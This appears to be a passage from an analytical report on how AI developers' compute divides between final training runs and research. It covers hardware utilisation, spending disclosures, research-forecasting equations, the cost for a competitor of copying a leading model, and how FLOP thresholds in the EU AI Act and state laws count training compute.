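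No published study has measured research and final runs on the same basis at any of the three companies, so k has to be estimated from other clusters. Idle time and MFU recorded there suggest that research jobs average 15% to 19% of peak over the hours they hold chips. If a final run reaches 35% of peak, k is 0.43 to 0.54. If it reaches 23%, the middle of Denain and Wu's range, k is 0.65 to 0.83. These values leave out reserved chips that no job is using, which would lower k if research leaves more of them idle than final runs do.

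Final runs with a lot of reinforcement learning could push k above 1. Beam's pre-training averaged about 14% over 3.2 million GPU-hours. If its later training ran at 7.7% for 7 million more, the whole final run averaged just under 10%, and research at 15% would get about 1.5 times as much computation from a GPU-hour as the final run did. k was probably closer to 1, since Reflection's research must have included some reinforcement learning too and the 7.7% leaves out attention. GPT-4.5 was mostly a pre-training run, so this matters less for OpenAI in 2024 than for a developer today.

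k also depends on price and hardware, because research may run on older chips that give less computation per dollar. Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's fleet allow a rough check:

1. The fleet grew from 103,000 H100e to 386,000 during 2024. At a constant growth rate it averaged about 214,000, which gives 1.9 billion H100e-hours for the year.
2. OpenAI's compute spending that year was $6.8 billion, counting research compute at $2 billion. This works out to about $3.60 per H100e-hour, well above the $2.12 in the middle of the GPT-4.5 estimate.
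3. R&D took 74% of the spending. If it also took 74% of the hours, it had about 1.4 billion.
4. GPT-4.5's 185 million hours were 13% of those, compared with 7.8% of the dollars.

On these numbers, k would be about 0.55 even if every chip were equally busy. A utilisation gap of 0.65 lowers k to 0.36 and raises final runs to about 23% of OpenAI's FLOP. But the fleet estimate could be too low, or the spending figures too high. OpenAI may also have paid more than $2.12 an hour for GPT-4.5's chips. If so, the 9.6% was too low, and part of the correction belongs in s rather than k.

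A k between about 0.35 and 0.8 seems reasonable for OpenAI in 2024, which puts final runs at 12% to 23% of its R&D FLOP.

### The assumed MFU is already in the spending share

Putting a k into the formula is less simple for MiniMax and Z.ai, because s already depends on an assumed MFU. Their final-run costs are FLOP divided by that MFU. For the same model and budget, assuming a lower MFU increases the estimated GPU-hours, which raises the final run's cost and its share of spending.

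At $2.12 an hour, Z.ai's $216 million buys 102 million GPU-hours. If the 12.3% used for final runs were all pre-training at an MFU of 23%, it would deliver about 1.0e25 FLOP. The table keeps that FLOP count and the budget fixed, and changes only the MFU of the final runs and of other work.

| Assumed MFU of final runs | Share of spending | Share of FLOP, other work at 12% MFU | Share of FLOP, other work at 6% MFU |
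|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 19% | 22% | 37% |
| 23% | 12% | 21% | 35% |
| 35% | 8% | 20% | 34% |

The assumed MFU of final runs changes their share of spending by more than a factor of two but hardly affects their share of FLOP. Their FLOP are calculated from the model's design, so the assumption only affects how many GPU-hours remain for everything else. The FLOP share depends much more on the MFU of research, which nobody outside the company knows. It also depends on the price of a GPU-hour. With research at 12% MFU and final runs at 23%, final runs account for 15% of FLOP at $1.50 per GPU-hour and 29% at $3, because the same budget buys fewer hours of research at the higher price.

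Taking k from another source can therefore mix different assumptions about final-run utilisation. For example, Z.ai's s of 12.3% assumes final runs at about 23% utilisation, whereas a k of 0.34 might be calculated from research at 12% and final runs at 35%. Combining them gives a FLOP share of 29%. Using 35% for both lowers s to 8% and the FLOP share to 20%.

GPT-4.5's cost is calculated from the number of chips, the days of training and the price, so its share of spending does not depend on MFU. Its FLOP count does, and would be 1.0e26 at an MFU of 15% and 2.3e26 at 35%. OpenAI's spending share is therefore more certain than its FLOP figure, while the FLOP in Z.ai's final runs are more certain than their cost. Comparing the three companies in either dollars or FLOP mixes estimates made in these two ways.

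### What companies have disclosed since March 2026

Denain and Wu expected the stock market listings of OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic to provide more data. Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026 and reported compute and infrastructure expenses of $8.945 billion for the first half of the year, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) divides the total as follows:

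| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The last two rows are the outlet's estimates, which put training, research and internal use at 66% or more of the total in 2026, up from about half in 2025. The category is broader than R&D compute because it includes Anthropic's own use of Claude. Some of that use is research work, such as writing training code, and some presumably isn't.

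The filing doesn't separate final runs from experiments. Anthropic describes its compute as a single resource shared by all workloads and doesn't disclose how it decides the split. Final runs would account for half of the $5.93 billion only if they cost about $3 billion in six months, seven to eight times the middle estimate for GPT-4.5. To calculate the share of final runs, an outsider would have to estimate their FLOP or GPU-hours, as Denain and Wu did for the other companies.

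The filing does allow a check on earlier figures from press reports. Epoch AI had used such reports to put Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for inference, a total of $6.8 billion. It based the inference figure on a reported 40% gross margin on $4.5 billion of revenue. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took a total of $7.3 billion from the draft prospectus, so the press-based total was only 7% too low. On Epoch AI's figures, R&D took 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November added third-quarter results, which don't help to separate training from research either. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts them at $16.96 billion of revenue and an operating loss of $567 million.

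OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said won't take place in 2026, so the leaked accounts are the closest substitute for a public filing. They show that OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, of which $10.59 billion counted as R&D and $6.05 billion as the cost of revenue. R&D was 62% of the total, somewhat more than the roughly even split between R&D and inference that Epoch AI had inferred from reported figures. The R&D payments also exceeded the $9 billion that Epoch AI had projected for R&D compute in 2025, which supports its argument that OpenAI used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. However, some of the money may have paid for services other than compute, and OpenAI may have bought more R&D compute from other providers.

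Anthropic's spending would also be harder to convert to FLOP than that of any of the three companies Epoch AI studied. Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from NVIDIA and AMD, and the filing doesn't disclose how much of each it uses. These chips differ in peak FLOP/s and hourly price, so even with a measured k, the conversion would require the split between chips.

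## Using these estimates in forecasts and compute thresholds

Forecasters often need only the growth rate of compute, which a constant proportional error in utilisation doesn't affect. If a company's chips run at 20% of peak every year and an analyst assumes 40%, each year's estimate is twice the true value but the growth rate is correct. The error matters more for legal thresholds set at a fixed number of FLOP, because a twofold error can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

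### When utilisation changes a trend

The yearly growth factors of the terms in the spending formula multiply:

```
growth in FLOP = growth in spending × growth in peak FLOP per dollar × growth in utilisation
```

If utilisation rises from 20% to 40% over two years, it multiplies delivered compute by √2, or about 1.4, each year, an increase that spending and chip counts don't capture. If utilisation in a developer's final runs instead drops from 35% to 23% over two years because half the runs' GPU-hours now go to reinforcement learning, the factor is about 0.8 a year.

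Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in compute spending at 4× a year for Anthropic and 3× for OpenAI as of November 2026. Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so the table only illustrates the conversion. It assumes spending grows 4× a year and combines the three utilisation trends with two price trends. In one, FLOP per dollar improves by 30% a year, its historical rate. In the other, the price of the same computation rises by 30%, as it did in early 2026.

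| Utilisation | FLOP growth if FLOP per dollar improves 30% | FLOP growth if prices rise 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 35% to 23% in two years | 4.2× | 2.5× |
| Constant | 5.2× | 3.1× |
| Rises from 20% to 40% in two years | 7.4× | 4.4× |

Gains in utilisation can't continue for long. A company that reached 40% and kept improving by a factor of 1.4 a year would be at about 80% after two years and above 100% after three. ByteDance's 55% on 12,288 chips is the highest figure among the large runs described here, so a company at 40% can probably improve by less than a factor of 1.4. A company that starts lower can gain more. If xAI went from 11% to its target of 50%, it would get a one-time increase of 4.5 times in the computation delivered by the same chips.

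Epoch AI's analysis of the largest training runs since 2018 found that training compute grew about 4.2× a year, which it attributed to more chips (1.7× a year), longer runs (1.5×) and faster chips (1.4×). Among the 22 models for which it had utilisation figures, utilisation rose 1.1× a year, with a 90% interval from 1.0 to 1.2. That would account for about 7% of the growth in compute, but Epoch AI left utilisation out of the main analysis because the sample and the trend were both small.

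Epoch AI also found that the three factors together grew at about the same rate as its estimates of training compute. This is weaker evidence against a utilisation trend than it looks, because when Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from chips and time using a default utilisation, the two figures agree by construction and neither reflects a real change in utilisation.

Later data don't show the rise continuing. At 1.1× a year, the 35% average for Llama 3.1 in 2024 would have reached 42% in 2026, but Beam averaged about 14% over the elapsed time of its pre-training and less in its later training. The figures come from different companies, models and chips, so the drop isn't a measured trend. But it makes a steady gain from utilisation a poor assumption for forecasts, especially as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of final runs.

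### Research compute in forecasting models

Some forecasts of AI progress treat experiments as an input to research, alongside people. A common equation comes from the economics of ideas. Researchers at Epoch AI have used it to estimate returns to software research, and Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, has used it to ask whether automated research could speed itself up:

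```
growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × R^λ
```

A is software efficiency, meaning how little compute an AI system needs for a given result. R is the research input, which can be people, compute or a mixture. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work as R grows, and β accounts for ideas getting harder to find as A rises. θ is a constant that sets the scale.

When R grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at r = λ/β times that rate. If AI systems do all the research, R grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). That growth rate rises over time if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

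A constant error in R does no harm, because θ absorbs it when the forecaster fits the equation to past data. A drifting error changes r. Suppose software efficiency and research spending both grow 3× a year, and a forecaster uses dollars as the measure of R. The estimate of r is then exactly 1. In delivered FLOP, it could be on either side:

| Utilisation in research | Growth of R in FLOP | Estimated r |
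|---|---|---|
| Falls from 35% to 23% in two years | 2.4× a year | 1.24 |
| Constant | 3× a year | 1.00 |
| Rises from 20% to 40% in two years | 4.2× a year | 0.76 |

These figures assume constant prices and treat compute as the only input, but they show that the choice of unit can reverse the prediction.

Forethought's question is usually about a fixed stock of chips, which can deliver more FLOP if utilisation rises. If research runs at 15% of peak and AI agents could raise that to 40%, the same chips would deliver 2.7 times as much computation. A model that holds research compute constant would miss this gain, while one that extrapolates it as a long-run trend would overstate later growth.

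Other models separate people from compute. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, combines coding labour with experiment compute in its model from late 2025, and then multiplies the result by a measure of how well researchers choose experiments. It counts experiment compute in H100-equivalents. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated a similar function in 2025 from data on four AI companies, starting from research spending and converting it to compute with a rental price. Both use a function of this form:

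```
R = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)
```

K is experiment compute, L is labour and α is the weight on compute. The exponent ρ determines how easily compute and labour can replace each other. When ρ is negative, each input limits what the other can do, so adding researchers without adding compute eventually stops helping.

Neither H100-equivalents nor dollars divided by a price include utilisation. With α = 0.5 and ρ = −1, and today's K and L both set to 1, the omission has the following effect:

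| Experiment compute | Research input with today's labour | Research input with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 1 | 2 |
| K = 2 | 1.33 | 4 |

Doubling utilisation doubles K, which raises research input by a third today but doubles it once AI systems have made labour abundant. An error in utilisation therefore matters most in the scenarios these models are built to study.

Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which what matters is experiment compute relative to the size of the largest models, since some ideas have to be tested at close to full scale. In this version, the result depends on whether a company's share is measured in spending or in FLOP. Of OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024, about 9.4 times as much went to other work as to final runs. But if final runs took 12% to 23% of its FLOP, the rest of its research used only 3.3 to 7.3 times as much computation as the final runs.

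FLOP isn't a perfect unit for research either, because memory speed limits text generation. Epoch AI reported in the same November update that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6×. If experiments increasingly consist of agents and rollouts, a series in H100-equivalents may understate how fast useful research capacity is growing, even if FLOP utilisation falls.

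### Can a follower copy a leader for the price of the final run?

Denain and Wu suggest that a competitor who learns what works could reproduce a leader's results for a fraction of the cost. Based on OpenAI's 2024 figures, that fraction would be about a tenth, or $480 million of the $5 billion.

A follower's costs depend much more on its own utilisation than on the uncertain share of OpenAI's FLOP that went to final runs. A follower pays for GPU-hours, and if final runs took 20% of OpenAI's FLOP instead of 9.6%, they would still have taken the same hours and dollars. But if the follower's chips did half as many FLOP per hour as OpenAI's at the same hourly price, the final runs would cost it $960 million, or 19% of OpenAI's budget. ByteDance's engineers raised MFU by more than half during a single long run, so a company that knows the recipe but lacks this experience could easily start that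 far behind.

The follower would also have to do some experiments of its own. Applying the two Chinese companies' shares to $480 million of final runs gives:

| R&D compute of the follower | Cost | Saving compared with $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs only | $0.5 billion | 90% |
| Final runs are 22.6%, as at MiniMax | $2.1 billion | 58% |
| Final runs are 12.3%, as at Z.ai | $3.9 billion | 22% |

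If Z.ai's share is between 6% and 24%, the cost would be between $2 billion and $8 billion, so the data are compatible with a large saving or none. These estimates probably overstate the cost of pure copying, though, because both companies also did original research.

However, a follower that learns newer techniques could match an older model for much less than its developer paid for the final run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the techniques behind reasoning models cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. In its example, a model that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

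Developers have sometimes caught up with new AI systems quickly. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek-R1 took an estimated 4e24 FLOP, compared with a speculative 4e25 for o1, though nobody outside OpenAI knows the o1 figure well.

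Followers can also train on a leader's output. About 4 billion tokens are enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's ability to a smaller model, and MiniMax may have taken 100 billion tokens from Claude. But less of the ability transfers to smaller models. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on its output scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8%.

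Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that training on a leading developer's model outputs shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but does not close it. A new training run can also take three months, during which the leader keeps advancing. Matching last year's model can therefore cost less than the leader's final training run, but matching its current model probably costs more.

### What counts towards a legal threshold

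Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines add a lower, indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

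California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations, including the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. New York's amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same definition. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the signed Illinois law in similar terms.

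| | EU guidelines, for systemic risk | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count |
| Generated training data | Count, including discarded samples, unless the data are publicly accessible | Not mentioned |
| Exploratory experiments | Need not count if only people learn from them | Not mentioned |
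| Failed runs | Not named, but the same exception probably covers them | Not mentioned |
| Larger models whose output trains a smaller one | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Recomputation to save memory | Need not count | Not mentioned |

The state laws' phrase "original training run" most naturally excludes experiments and failed runs, but it doesn't settle whether the compute used to generate training data counts. The EU guidelines count compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, and the same rule would cover the 10 to 30 answers per prompt that Meta generated for Llama 3. The guidelines also count the compute used to train any models whose parameters the developer averages together. But developers don't have to count the compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can access,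 so the same computation can be included or excluded depending on whether the developer publishes the data.

Excluding experiments makes sense if the aim is to identify capable models, but it means that a threshold tracks only part of a company's effort. GPT-5 probably took less final-run compute than GPT-4.5 while OpenAI's total R&D compute rose, and GPT-5 outperformed the older model on many useful tasks. Leaving out the larger model in distillation widens the gap between counted compute and total effort, since a small model can gain ability from a larger one that took far more compute to train.

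A developer would greatly overstate the compute used in reinforcement learning if it multiplied all its GPU-hours by the utilisation it reached in pre-training. Rollouts can take 70% of a step's time, but generating a token takes about 2N FLOP, while training on it takes 6N. If the model trains once on each token, rollouts account for only about a quarter of the FLOP.

The EU guidelines let developers count operations from the model's design or multiply chips, time, peak performance and utilisation, as long as the result is accurate to within 30%. Their examples assume 50% utilisation. An image model trained for 200,000 hours on A100 chips comes to about 1.1e23 FLOP, just above the lower threshold, but would fall below that threshold at any utilisation under 46%. A language model trained for 370,000 H100-hours comes to 6.5e23 FLOP, but would come to 1.8e23 at Beam's 14% utilisation.

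A developer can measure its own utilisation, but a hardware counter would include recomputation, which the guidelines exclude. Full recomputation would make the count a third too high and use up most of the permitted error. Outsiders have a harder task because they have to assume a utilisation figure. GPT-4.5 is well over the American threshold if its MFU was 35%, but almost exactly at the threshold if its MFU was 15%.

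Both kinds of estimate leave room for dispute. The Commission's Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* calls for standardised methods and discusses how to verify declared and undeclared training runs. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider how simple the definitions are to apply and whether outsiders can verify them. A FLOP count is hard for outsiders to verify unless the developer publishes the model's design and the number of training tokens.

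### Thresholds in money

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) initially defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train and had a "compute cost" of more than $100 million. Compute cost meant the cost of the final training run at average published cloud prices when training began, so it excluded experiments. A model distilled from a frontier model qualified at a compute cost of $5 million.

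On H100s, the $100 million condition would have excluded almost nothing:

| Utilisation | H100-hours for 10^25 FLOP | H100-hours for 10^26 FLOP | Cost of 10^26 FLOP at $2.35 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.6 million | 56 million | $132 million |
| 35% | 8.0 million | 80 million | $189 million |
| 14% | 20 million | 201 million | $471 million |

At that price, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost less than $100 million only with utilisation above 66%. The cost threshold would have mattered more on newer chips that give more FLOP per dollar. The $5 million threshold for distilled models was less closely tied to a fixed amount of computation. It corresponds to about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP at 35% utilisation and 7.6 × 10^23 at 10%, so a less efficient developer would have crossed it with less computation.

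Lawmakers dropped both dollar tests in the amendment that New York's governor signed on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amended Act closely tracks California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The only remaining financial test is revenue, and developers with more than $500 million a year have extra duties. This test can be applied using company accounts, without estimating compute.

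A threshold in compute cost alone would be harder to apply because compute prices change. One bill before the Illinois General Assembly covered developers that had trained a model with at least $100 million of compute at prevailing cloud prices. A run of 50 million H100-hours would have cost $85 million at the one-year contract rate of October 2025 and $118 million at the rate of March 2026, so it would have met the threshold only at the later rate.

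Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 FLOP, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Utilisation errors have a fairly small effect on the timing of such projections. If training compute keeps growing at 4.2× a year, an estimate that is double the true value puts the date a threshold is crossed about six months too early, and one that is triple puts it about nine months too early. For a single model near the threshold, the same error can determine whether the law is judged to apply.
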